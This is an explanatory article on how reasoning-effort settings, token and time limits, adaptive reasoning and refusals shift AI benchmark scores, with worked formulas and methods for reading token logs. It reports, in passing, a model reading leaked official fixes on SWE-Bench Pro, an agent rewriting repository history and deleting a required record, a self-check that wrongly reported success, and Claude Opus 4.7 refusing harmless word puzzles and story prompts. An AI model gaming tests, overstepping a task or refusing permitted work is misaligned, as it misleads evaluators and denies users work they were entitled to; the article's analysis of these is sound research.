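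Users can like a model's answers less at higher effort even when accuracy rises. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models by asking people to choose between two responses during ordinary chats. GPT-5 ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, after adjustment for response style. The non-reasoning GPT-5 Chat tied for first. These rankings measure preference rather than correctness, and Scale AI cautions that OpenAI had optimized the reasoning model for developers' uses, including coding and agents. Artificial Analysis had ranked high effort first, so the choice of measure can reverse the order of the effort levels.

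### Timeouts and unfinished answers

A model that reasons longer is more likely to reach a limit before it answers. At xhigh reasoning effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests on Pencil Puzzle Bench failed without returning anything. All the failures came between one and four hours after the request, which suggests a time limit on the server.

Waugh counted these requests as unsolved puzzles, which gave the reported score of 27.0%. About 42% of the answers the model did return were correct. Without a time limit, the score would probably fall between the two, since the puzzles that took longest may also have been the hardest. A user with the same time limit would see the same failures, so 27.0% accurately describes the service at that time, but it understates what the model could do with more time.

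Token limits have a similar effect. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B use up to 24,000 tokens for each ordering problem. It scored 87.0% overall but 100% on the problems it finished, so essentially all the marks it lost were on unfinished answers.

Vendors sometimes choose a lower effort level to stay within such limits. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at high effort because higher levels sometimes exceeded the API's limit of 300,000 tokens. It also used high effort for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and warned that fixed time limits there lower the scores of models served more slowly. If a score falls at the highest effort level, readers need to know how many answers the model failed to finish before they can attribute the drop to the reasoning itself.

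### Different methods and abandoned answers

Effort can also change how a model approaches a task. Sun and colleagues found that coding agents (models that use software tools over many steps) checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

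Sometimes a more ambitious approach causes the failure. In a task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a record that the test required it to keep. Its lower-effort attempt left the record alone and passed. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort checked its solution against a numerical requirement and found that it passed, but the solution failed that requirement in the official test.

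Part of the apparent benefit of higher effort on the original SWE-Bench Pro came from models searching more persistently for the answer. The benchmark left the official fix for some problems in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort level.

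A model may also find the right answer and then abandon it as it continues to reason. Comparing final answers at two effort levels can suggest that this happened but cannot prove it. When Sun and colleagues raised the Inkling model from low to medium effort on GPQA Diamond, it solved 16 more questions overall, but it failed all four medium-effort attempts on five questions it had solved at low effort.

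Inkling may never have known the answers to some of the five questions it lost with more reasoning. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct, and each question has four options, so someone guessing at random would solve a question 68% of the time. To show that more reasoning led the model away from correct answers, a tester would need to stop it at several points, record its answer each time, and repeat the test often enough to rule out lucky guesses.

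A model solves somewhat different tasks at different effort levels, so always choosing the highest level is not necessarily the best strategy. Sun and colleagues tried starting at the lowest level and raising the effort only after an attempt failed a correctness check. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. However, some of the advantage probably comes from giving the model several attempts.

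### Why shorter reasoning can look better

Low effort can appear more efficient because it gives a correct answer sooner. But this does not show that each reasoning token is more useful. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, separated the two explanations by comparing responses at equal length. They tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro:

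1. The model answers a question at low or medium effort and stops by itself, for example after 600 reasoning tokens.
2. The researchers take its high-effort reasoning on the same question and cut it off at 600 tokens.
3. They make the model choose an answer from each piece of reasoning and compare the accuracy.

The lower effort levels scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. However, the high-effort reasoning had usually stopped partway through, while the lower-effort reasoning was complete, so the scores alone don't show that high effort makes the model reason less effectively.

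Carlon and colleagues then compared all the responses at 512 tokens and grouped them by whether the model had finished. Cases where only the lower-effort response had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to the lower-effort lead. Cases where neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within this group was statistically significant. Most of the lower-effort advantage at 512 tokens therefore came from finishing sooner. When the researchers let the high-effort responses finish, high effort could score higher.

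The best effort level can therefore depend on the token limit. If a tester stops every response at 512 tokens, low effort might score highest, even if high effort would score highest on the same questions and weights when responses are allowed to finish.

The cutoff alone can have a large effect. Qwen3-14B answered 50.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly with no reasoning. Its accuracy was 60.0% with a cutoff of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192 and 76.8% with no cutoff. The last few thousand tokens added almost nothing on average, because the model had already finished most of the questions.

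Telling Qwen3-14B in the prompt to be concise and stay within a stated number of tokens shortened its typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but did not consistently improve its accuracy at equal length. The size of the limit had little effect on reasoning length. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the median on GPQA Diamond only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

A different instruction, which asked the model to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points even when neither response had finished, so in this case the unfinished reasoning itself had improved. Either change can shorten reasoning, so total length does not distinguish them.

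### How far effort alone can move a score

Scores rise at different points on the effort scale. The table separates the gain from the first step (little or no reasoning to low effort) and the gain from all later steps. A dash means the testers did not report a level below low.

| Model and test | None or minimal to low, in points | Low to the highest level tested, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, eight combined benchmarks | +20 | +4 |
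| GPT-5.4, ordering up to 1,024 people | +20.6 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, ordering 2,048 people | −2.5 | +29.5 |
| GPT-5.2, pencil puzzles | +2.0 | +24.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web research | – | +4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, questions on Wikipedia articles | – | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web research | – | −2.0 |

Low effort gives most of the benefit on the easier tests but achieves little on the harder ones, where the gains come at higher levels. Score changes from the lowest effort level tested to the highest range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 79, including GPT-5.2's result on the "previous dose" test. The losses are small and often within the range of chance, while the largest gains are far too big for chance to explain. This range is too wide for any standard correction to convert a score at one effort level into an estimate for another.

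## Why can adjacent model versions score so differently?

When a model decides for itself whether to reason about each question, its test score is an average of its accuracy when it reasons and its accuracy when it answers directly, weighted by how often it does each.

Suppose a test has N questions and the model reasons on a fraction r of them. If it gets a fraction A of those right, they contribute r × N × A correct answers. It answers the other (1 − r) × N questions directly and gets a fraction D of them right. Adding the correct answers and dividing by N gives the score:

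score = r × A + (1 − r) × D

The table applies this to two invented versions of a model.

| Version | Reasoning share | Accuracy when reasoning | Accuracy when answering directly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 95% | 90% | 30% | 87.0% |
| Newer | 40% | 93% | 35% | 58.2% |

The newer version is more accurate in both modes but scores almost 29 points lower. If it reasoned as often as the older version, it would score 90.1%. Its better accuracy therefore adds about 3 points, and its lower reasoning share subtracts about 32. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an overall average falls while the average of every subgroup rises, because the mix of subgroups has changed.

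The phrase "more accurate in both modes" can mislead, because the two versions skipped reasoning on different sets of questions. The older version's 30% comes from a few questions, and the newer version's 35% comes from a much larger set. The comparison is fair only if neither version decides whether to reason based on a question's difficulty, but a well-trained model should decide that way.

### Which questions the model skips

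The cost of skipping is easier to see one question at a time. Call the model's chance of being right on a question p if it reasons and q if it answers directly, so that reasoning gains p − q. A model that always reasons scores the average of p over the whole test. Each time it skips reasoning, it replaces p with q and gives up the gain on that question. Summing over the skipped questions gives:

loss = share skipped × average gain that reasoning would have brought on the skipped questions

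The newer version above skips 60% of the questions. The table shows what that costs for three kinds of skipped question.

| Skipped questions | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Loss from skipping 60% of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 96% | 1.2 points |
| Hard but solvable | 93% | 35% | 34.8 points |
| Beyond the model | 5% | 3% | 1.2 points |

A model that reasons on 40% of questions can score almost as well as one that always reasons, or far worse. Xu and colleagues trained a small model that reasoned on only 22% of the MATH-500 questions and still scored higher than the version that always reasoned. Skipping reasoning raises the score when reasoning would make the answers worse.

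Benchmarks probably exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses in ordinary use when it skips reasoning. Test designers tend to avoid questions that every model or no model answers correctly, because these do not separate one model from another. Many of the remaining questions are hard but solvable, and skipping reasoning lowers accuracy most on those.

The formula treats reasoning as either on or off, but a model can also reason too briefly. The same argument applies, with q as the accuracy after brief reasoning. A score can therefore fall sharply even if the model reasons on every question.

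### Gains and losses in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. The new version no longer accepted a thinking budget, so developers who wanted reasoning had to let the model set the amount. Its results differed widely from those of Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, questions about office documents | 57.1% | 80.6% | +23.5 |
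| CharXiv Reasoning, without tools | 69.1% | 82.1% | +13.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 53.4% | 64.3% | +10.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, without tools | 40.0% | 46.9% | +6.9 |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 83.7% | 79.3% | −4.4 |
| MRCR v2 at 256K, retrieval from long conversations | 91.9% | 59.2% | −32.7 |
| Extended NYT Connections, word puzzles | 94.7% | 41.0% | −53.7 |

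All but the last row come from Anthropic's system card. The gains are too broad to suggest that Anthropic simply released a weaker model. *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi's blog roundup of results and reactions, also quotes a tester, Håvard Ihle, who found that Opus 4.7 without thinking used a tenth of the tokens to roughly match Opus 4.6 at high effort on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. At least on that test, direct answers had improved a great deal, as in the invented example.

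Some of the gains did not come from reasoning. Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to locate buttons and menus in screenshots, it scored 79.5% without tools, up from 57.7% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored 69.0% when Anthropic reran the benchmark at the old image resolution, so the higher resolution accounts for nearly half of the improvement. Anthropic published no similar test isolating a single cause of the large losses.

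### Refusals on the word puzzles

Connections, a daily puzzle in *The New York Times*, asks players to sort 16 words into four groups of related words. Lech Mazur maintains a harder version as a benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored 41.0% on it, down from 94.7% for the previous version, largely because it refused to answer many of the puzzles. Mazur reported that it refused more than half of them and scored 90.9% on the rest.

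If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, Opus 4.7's overall score of 41.0% and its 90.9% accuracy on the puzzles it answered imply that it refused about 55% of the puzzles. Had it answered those with the same accuracy, it would have scored 90.9%. Refusals therefore account for about 50 of the 54 points lost, leaving roughly 4 points for all other causes, including less reasoning and formatting errors. This split is approximate because the refused puzzles may have been easier or harder than the ones it answered.

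It is less clear why Opus 4.7 refused. Mazur described "content blocking on completely innocuous testing-style prompts", which could mean that a filter outside the model blocked them. Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically block requests that look like prohibited cybersecurity uses, and thezvi mentions an early bug that inserted malware warnings where they did not belong. Neither the safeguards nor the bug has an obvious connection to word puzzles. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests about as often as Opus 4.6, so the problem may have been specific to certain kinds of prompt.

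thezvi prefers another explanation, that Opus 4.7 performs worse on tasks it has no interest in. It did lead Mazur's persuasion benchmark, which is closer to real work than a word puzzle. But it also refused 13% of Mazur's short-story prompts, and creative writing is an odd task to call pointless.

Refusals cannot explain all of Mazur's results. On his Thematic Generalization Benchmark, which tests whether a model can infer a theme from examples, Opus 4.6 scored 80.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 72.8, and Mazur says that refusals played no part. Less reasoning or a change in training could have caused the drop.

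### The fall on long-context retrieval

MRCR v2, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether a model can find a particular item, such as the fourth poem on some topic, among similar items in a very long conversation. Anthropic used the hardest version, which has eight similar items. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2% on conversations of up to 256,000 tokens, and from 78.3% to 32.2% on those of up to about a million.

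The two models ran in different modes. Opus 4.6 had extended thinking with a budget of 64,000 tokens, whereas Opus 4.7 had adaptive reasoning at max effort. thezvi attributes Opus 4.6's strong result to its very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 does not support. That is a reasonable guess, since finding the fourth of eight similar poems involves listing the candidates and counting them, and a model that answers at once cannot make that list first. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026), a summary by a developer, says Anthropic explicitly concluded that the 64,000-token mode was superior. The system card gives the settings and notes the lower score, but it does not name the mode as the cause.

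Even if Opus 4.7 is as good as Opus 4.6 when it reasons, at 91.9%, the reasoning share that the formula gives for a score of 59.2% depends on how well Opus 4.7 answers directly. The score alone therefore cannot determine how often it reasoned.

| Assumed accuracy when answering directly | Reasoning share that gives 59.2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 64% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 22% |

Alternatively, Opus 4.7 may have reasoned every time and been right 59.2% of the time, either because it reasoned too briefly or because it had become worse at the task. All of these possibilities fit the published number.

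The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also changed between the versions. According to Anthropic, the same text can take up to 35% more tokens in Opus 4.7. Longer inputs are harder to search, so this may have lowered the score by a few points. It is unlikely to explain the full 33-point drop, because Opus 4.6 lost only about 14 points when the conversations became roughly four times as long.

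Training priorities may also have changed. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, posting as bcherny, said the company had been phasing out MRCR and kept it in the system card "for scientific honesty". He objected that the test stacks up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long contexts. He preferred GraphWalks, in which a model traces connections through a large network. Anthropic had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it did not release generally.

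Cherny may be right that MRCR is a poor guide to practical work, but that does not explain why a model scores so much lower on it than its predecessor. At most, it suggests that Anthropic had less reason to train for the test or to notice a decline. A user who needs a model to pick out one clause from eight near-identical contracts would still want to know about the drop.

Running Opus 4.6 on MRCR in adaptive mode at max effort would separate the main explanations, and this is possible because the model accepts both a thinking budget and adaptive reasoning. If its score fell to around 60%, adaptive mode would be the likely cause. If its score stayed near 92%, the cause would be Opus 4.7 itself, either its ability or when it reasons.

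### Does Opus 4.7 reason too little?

Users of the Claude app complained about this soon after the release. Mollick wrote that Opus 4.7 regularly treated work outside mathematics and coding as "low effort" and gave worse results, and that users could not override this in the app. Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, replied that the app had no router and that Anthropic had trained the model to decide when to think. He conceded that the behavior was "not tuned perfectly" in the app.

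The writer Kelsey Piper gave Opus 4.7 a thousand words of her unpublished fiction and asked who wrote them. Through the API with maximum thinking, it named her five times out of five. In the app it was unreliable, and sometimes succeeded only after she pressed it to think more. Five attempts is a small sample, and the app adds its own instructions, but the comparison at least shows that the model could do the task.

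This evidence doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 reasons less than Opus 4.6 overall. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, especially in the later turns of tasks with tools. The model may reason more on long technical work and less on short questions that look simple. That would fit the gains in software and the complaints about writing and research. It fits the MRCR result less well, because Anthropic ran that test at the highest effort level.

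Opus 4.7's lower score on BrowseComp is also hard to attribute to its decisions about when to reason. Anthropic obtained the 79.3% with thinking turned off, after finding that adaptive reasoning did slightly worse. Opus 4.6 led at limits of one, three and ten million tokens, and Anthropic concludes in the system card that Opus 4.6 makes better use of additional computation on this test. Anthropic also turned thinking off for Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where time limits penalize slow responses, and the model scored 69.4%, compared with 65.4% for Opus 4.6.

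Changes in how the model follows instructions may also have lowered some scores. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 takes instructions literally where earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so prompts written for an older model can produce unexpected results. Benchmarks usually keep their prompts fixed for fair comparison. If an old prompt calls for only the answer, a more literal model might leave out working that its predecessor would have written anyway, and any resulting drop in score would look like a decline in reasoning ability.

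Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports speculation among some users that Anthropic had deliberately scaled Claude back to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing resources to other projects. Benchmark scores cannot establish motive, because a vendor that wanted only to spare users needless waiting could produce the same pattern.

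Refusals caused most of the drop on Extended NYT Connections, one of the two largest. The cause of the other, on MRCR v2, is unsettled. The change of reasoning mode is the most likely explanation, but the published results are not enough to rule out a real loss of ability.

### Versions compared at the same effort level

Holding the effort level constant can reduce this confusion. In Waugh's puzzle experiment, scores improved slowly across three successive OpenAI models at medium effort.

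| Model, medium effort | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% |

These figures correspond to 18, 23 and 28 puzzles solved out of 300. The gain across two upgrades is ten puzzles, and chance could account for much of it. The Opus results, by contrast, include large jumps and sharp drops.

The three models may have done different amounts of reasoning despite the steady trend, since "medium" can mean a different amount in each version. Setting all three to "medium" removes variation caused by changes in the default level, but not variation from other sources.

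The chosen effort level can also determine which version scores higher. DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 at three settings: none, medium and highest. Opus 4.7 did better at none and highest but worse at medium, so a tester who ran only the medium setting would have reported a regression. DuelLab defines these settings itself and translates them into each vendor's controls, so "medium" may not represent the same amount of reasoning in both versions.

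### Versions compared at default settings

Many testers leave the effort level at the vendor's default. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models this way on simulated billiards. Each model was given a picture of a table with seven balls, where an arrow showed the direction of the white cue ball and a number in the corner gave its speed. The model had to predict which balls and walls the cue ball would hit, and where every ball would be after one to five seconds.

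GPT-5.4 averaged 15.66% on ball collisions, and its successor, GPT-5.5, averaged 74.43%. GPT-5.5 also used about eight times as many tokens, and most of the extra tokens were for reasoning. Both models had the same prompts and settings, so Wang and colleagues attribute the difference in token use to the models' default behavior.

Two other results suggest that reasoning explains most of the 59-point gap. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-Pro, which they describe as a deeper-reasoning configuration of GPT-5.4. It used about as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored slightly higher, at 78.02%. More reasoning within GPT-5.4 therefore raised the score as much as upgrading to GPT-5.5 did.

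Predicting final positions provides a second check, because the researchers disabled chain-of-thought for that task. At one second, GPT-5.4 scored 80.86% and GPT-5.5 scored 86.93%, a gap of only about 6 points when neither version was supposed to reason.

GPT-5.4's score of 16% on ball collisions is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues chose the friction so that collisions would occur in about half of the scenes. If they mean collisions between balls, a model that always predicted no collision should be right at least half of the time. They suggest that uncertain models tend to predict that nothing will happen, but this tendency alone should not produce a score that low. The scoring may be stricter than the description implies, or some answers may have failed for reasons unrelated to physics.

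The Claude models moved in the opposite direction. On wall collisions, Opus 4.6 scored 82.50% and Opus 4.7 scored 22.55%, a larger fall than on the word puzzles. Yet Opus 4.7 scored 77.93% on final positions after one second. Like GPT-5.4, it did poorly on the questions where the researchers allowed reasoning and well on the one where they did not. This pattern would be expected if the model answered directly even when allowed to reason. The prompts may have encouraged direct answers, since they asked for a fixed format with no extra text. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the paper reports no separate token count for Opus 4.7 and some of the model's responses were missing.

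Comparing models at their default settings shows what customers will get if they change only the model name. At default settings, GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at predicting collisions, but it also used far more tokens. The result is a poor measure of how much more capable the new model is, because GPT-5.4 could have achieved nearly all of the improvement with more reasoning.

Limits set by the tester can distort a comparison just as much. Opus 4.7 scored 69.3% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with up to 300,000 tokens per attempt. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had published a score 22 points lower for Opus 4.6, 47.0%, but with a cap of 120,000 reasoning tokens. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 itself, the model scored 51.9% with the same cap and 66.2% at high effort without it, about 3 points below Opus 4.7.

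## Can token counts show whether a model reasoned?

Wang and colleagues published no separate token count for Claude Opus 4.7, which made its poor results on simulated billiards hard to explain. A count for each question would have helped. If the model wrote 30 tokens on most of the questions it missed and 3,000 on most of those it got right, skipped reasoning would be a likely explanation.

Vendors usually hide the text of a model's reasoning, so token counts are often the best evidence available to outside testers. They are easy to collect because the API normally returns them with each response. But a count only measures how much text a model generated, not whether that text contained reasoning or improved the answer.

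### Reading a token log

For each question, a tester needs the reasoning tokens, the total output tokens, the visible answer and whether the answer was correct. The analysis has four steps:

1. Read the number of reasoning tokens that the vendor reports.
2. If the vendor reports none, estimate the length of the visible answer in tokens and subtract it from the billed output tokens.
3. Plot the counts for all the questions.
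4. Compare accuracy on questions with short responses and questions with long ones.

The plot matters because an average doesn't show how often the model reasoned. A model that averages 1,000 reasoning tokens per question may have written about 1,000 every time, or 5,000 on a fifth of the questions and none on the rest. In the second case, the plot would show two separate clusters and a reasoning share of 20%. If there is no gap between short and long responses, any dividing line is arbitrary, and the tester should try several. A narrow spike, such as the cluster at 516 tokens in some coding-agent logs, needs a separate explanation.

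A comparison of accuracy on short and long responses is easy to misread, because models tend to reason more about hard questions. Suppose a model gets 95% of the questions right when its responses are short and 60% when they are long. Reasoning may still have helped a lot, since the model might have solved only 20% of the hard questions without it. To measure the benefit, a tester has to compare answers to the same questions with and without reasoning.

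Matching by question also helps when comparing two versions of a model. If the newer version's additional errors fall mostly on questions where its token count dropped from thousands to almost none, less reasoning is a likely cause. If the counts on those questions barely changed, the errors probably have another cause.

### Estimating hidden reasoning

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a study by the AI company Nous Research, shows how to estimate the amount of reasoning a vendor hides. To check how much of the reasoning each vendor returned, Nous Research first divided the number of characters in the returned text, including the answer, by the number of billed tokens. A complete text usually has a little over three characters per token, so a much lower figure means some of the text is missing.

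| Models | Characters returned per billed token | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 3 to 3.4 | The full reasoning |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8 | Most of the reasoning, perhaps filtered |
| Gemini models | About 1 | A version condensed to about a third |
| OpenAI models and other Claude models | 0.3 | A summary |

For the models in the last row, the returned summary did not get longer as the reasoning did, so its length did not show how long the reasoning was.

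The reasoning counts that vendors reported were often unreliable too. Claude models returned the length of the summary, and some other models occasionally returned a reasoning count larger than the total output, which is impossible. When a count failed its checks and the reasoning text was unavailable, Nous Research used this estimate:

reasoning tokens = total output tokens − (characters in the answer ÷ 3.1)

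If a vendor bills 1,000 tokens for a response with a 310-character answer, the answer accounts for about 100 tokens and the hidden reasoning for about 900.

This method works well for long reasoning but poorly for short reasoning attached to a long answer. By the formula, a 3,100-character answer takes up 1,000 tokens, but at the ratios in the first row of the table, it could take up anywhere from 912 to 1,033. If the model also reasoned for 50 tokens, the estimate of its reasoning could be anywhere from below zero to 83 tokens. Testers can avoid most of this error by choosing questions with very short answers.

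Nous Research found that the number of reasoning tokens billed often depends little on how much reasoning a question needs. It asked models five questions that required no reasoning, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered correctly, but reasoning models spent hundreds of tokens on average. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many.

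Counts are also hard to compare between models that solve a problem in the same way. On a competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. In the published examples, both models set up the same equation and reached the correct answer, 220. gpt-oss-120b wrote in clipped phrases and checked its result less, but it didn't skip any essential step.

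Differences in token counts within a single model are more informative. When gpt-oss-120b was given the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors, it recalled the standard answer in a few short sentences. When Nous Research changed the puzzle so that two doors hid prizes, the model worked through the probabilities at length. Such a contrast can show when a model is reasoning, though the study's ratios are rough because it used few questions and only five attempts at each.

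### Reasoning in the visible answer

Subtracting the visible answer's tokens assumes that the answer contains no reasoning. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, describes "Instruct" models for which this is false. Vendors sell these models as replying without long working, but on AIME mathematics problems, several wrote thousands of tokens of partial attempts and self-questioning before they answered.

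One such model, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first Qwen3 release with thinking off. Both models were nominally answering without reasoning, so a reader could easily mistake the effect of the extra text for better direct answers.

Marie then tested several Instruct models on AIME questions with a new prompt and a range of token limits, using older models for comparison. Many of them depended on this visible reasoning, and the amount they needed varied widely. He concludes that accuracy on these tests is misleading unless the tester also reports how many tokens the model generated.

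Ariel and colleagues measured how often this happens and how much it distorts results. They reviewed 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answers and found that only four restricted the direct answer. In the other 16, a model could reason in both conditions, which would make chain-of-thought look less useful than it was.

The researchers had each model answer every question in the same three ways as the fraction problem described earlier. In the first, the model used chain-of-thought. In the second, they asked it for only the final answer (a requested answer). In the third, they wrote the opening of the response and let the model add at most 16 tokens (a forced answer).

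The main experiment covered 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). The researchers used 24 prompt templates, drawn at random with some repeats, because small changes in wording can affect accuracy.

A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, models gave long answers to 43% of the questions on each mathematics test and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

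To find out whether the long answers contained reasoning, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of 2,525 requested answers. It looked for at least one step, such as a calculation or deduction, that the question did not already state. At most 1% of the short answers on any test contained such a step, compared with 68% of the long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the remaining long answers only added text. The share of long answers is therefore an upper limit on how often a model reasoned.

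The next table gives accuracy on MATH-500. Each row compares answers to the same questions.

| Length of the requested answer | Forced answer | Requested answer | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens or fewer | 27.9% | 24.3% | – |
| More than 16 tokens | 17.7% | 38.0% | 46.9% |

The lower forced accuracy in the second row suggests that models tended to write long answers to harder questions. On those questions, writing at length closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between forced answers and chain-of-thought. In the median model it closed 47%, so a long requested answer is only a partial substitute for full chain-of-thought.

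Another experiment makes it more likely that the working caused the improvement. The researchers reworded only the sentence that asked for the final answer, which changed how often models answered at length. The share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points in 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500. In each case, accuracy rose with the share of long answers, while forced accuracy stayed flat.

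### How long answers change a ranking

Ariel and colleagues also tested Qwen4-Max, the commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The 2.7-point gain understates how much the model benefits from reasoning. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so that baseline already included most of the benefit.

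Answer lengths can correct for much of this. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones score like forced answers, then:

gain over requested answers = (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

The same effect can reverse a comparison between two models. A model that gains 40 points over forced answers but gives long answers 80% of the time would gain only about 8 points over requested answers. Another model that gains 20 points over forced answers and never gives long answers would still gain 20 points. The first model benefits more from written reasoning, but the usual test would rank it second.

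Changing the baseline in this way reversed the order of about one pair of models in five (20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Switching between two prompt templates reversed only 4% to 8%. Even among the 314 pairs on MATH-500 whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

The length correction reduced misordered pairs from 84 to 24, out of 406, on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. The correction needs few questions, because on mathematics a sample of 50 gave nearly the same share of long answers as the full test.

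Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. When the researchers put five GSM8K questions and their bare answers before the real question, accuracy fell by 5.67 points with requested answers but rose by 2.87 with forced ones. The examples cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, and the loss of accuracy appeared to occur largely because the models were discouraged from showing their working. A tester who adds examples between two runs may change the amount of reasoning without changing the effort setting.

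Forced answers are also an imperfect baseline. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 questions, but its accuracy rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Starting the reply evidently helped this model for reasons mostly unrelated to the length of its working.

### Where length did not mark reasoning

Ariel and colleagues kept one benchmark, HotpotQA, aside to test their conclusions. Its questions require the model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers are long names, so the researchers allowed 64 tokens for forced answers.

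Correction with the 16-token threshold failed to reduce disagreement between the two baselines, which differed on 84 of 406 pairs of models before it and 88 after. Models went past 16 tokens in 37% of their requested answers, but only 20% of those long answers contained a reasoning step. Raising the threshold to 64 tokens did not help, because only 13% of the answers with reasoning were longer than that. A model can connect two facts in one short sentence, so an answer with reasoning may be shorter than one that only gives a long name with some extra wording.

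Chain-of-thought also raised HotpotQA scores by a median of only 0.7 points, so small errors were enough to change the models' ranking. Before using a length threshold on a new test, a tester should read a sample of answers above and below the threshold.

### When the count is wrong

In July 2026, a developer posting as Ben_B reported in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-5.6* that GPT-5.6's output token counts were about nine times too high. He runs ChessBench, which has language models play chess against each other. Each request is for one move, so the visible answer is about four tokens long. For the move "d1d4", the API returned counts of 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens.

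Ben_B and another user worked out a likely cause. The API returned GPT-5.6's reasoning in pieces of about 512 tokens, and after each piece it seemed to add the running total to the output count, on top of the correct amount. In the other user's test, the model wrote 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and a four-character answer. If the pieces were equal, the running totals would add up to four times 3,624, or 14,496. Adding the correct reasoning count and four tokens for the answer gives 18,124, the number the API returned.

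Two other checks support this explanation. In one test, the model stopped at its limit of 16,384 tokens, but the API reported 273,250 output tokens. Ben_B also timed his requests. Calculated from the reasoning counts, all 715 of his GPT-5.6 calls ran at 60 to 92 tokens per second, but calculated from the output count, his worst call would have run at about 2,000.

OpenAI appears to have charged for the higher count. Ben_B multiplied his output tokens by the published prices, and the result matched his bill of about $320 to a tenth of a cent. He estimated that he should have been charged about $36. An OpenAI staff member asked for request details and passed the case to a specialized team. A later post relayed that OpenAI's Codex team had been looking into the problem and had made improvements, but OpenAI had not confirmed the cause or announced refunds in the thread.

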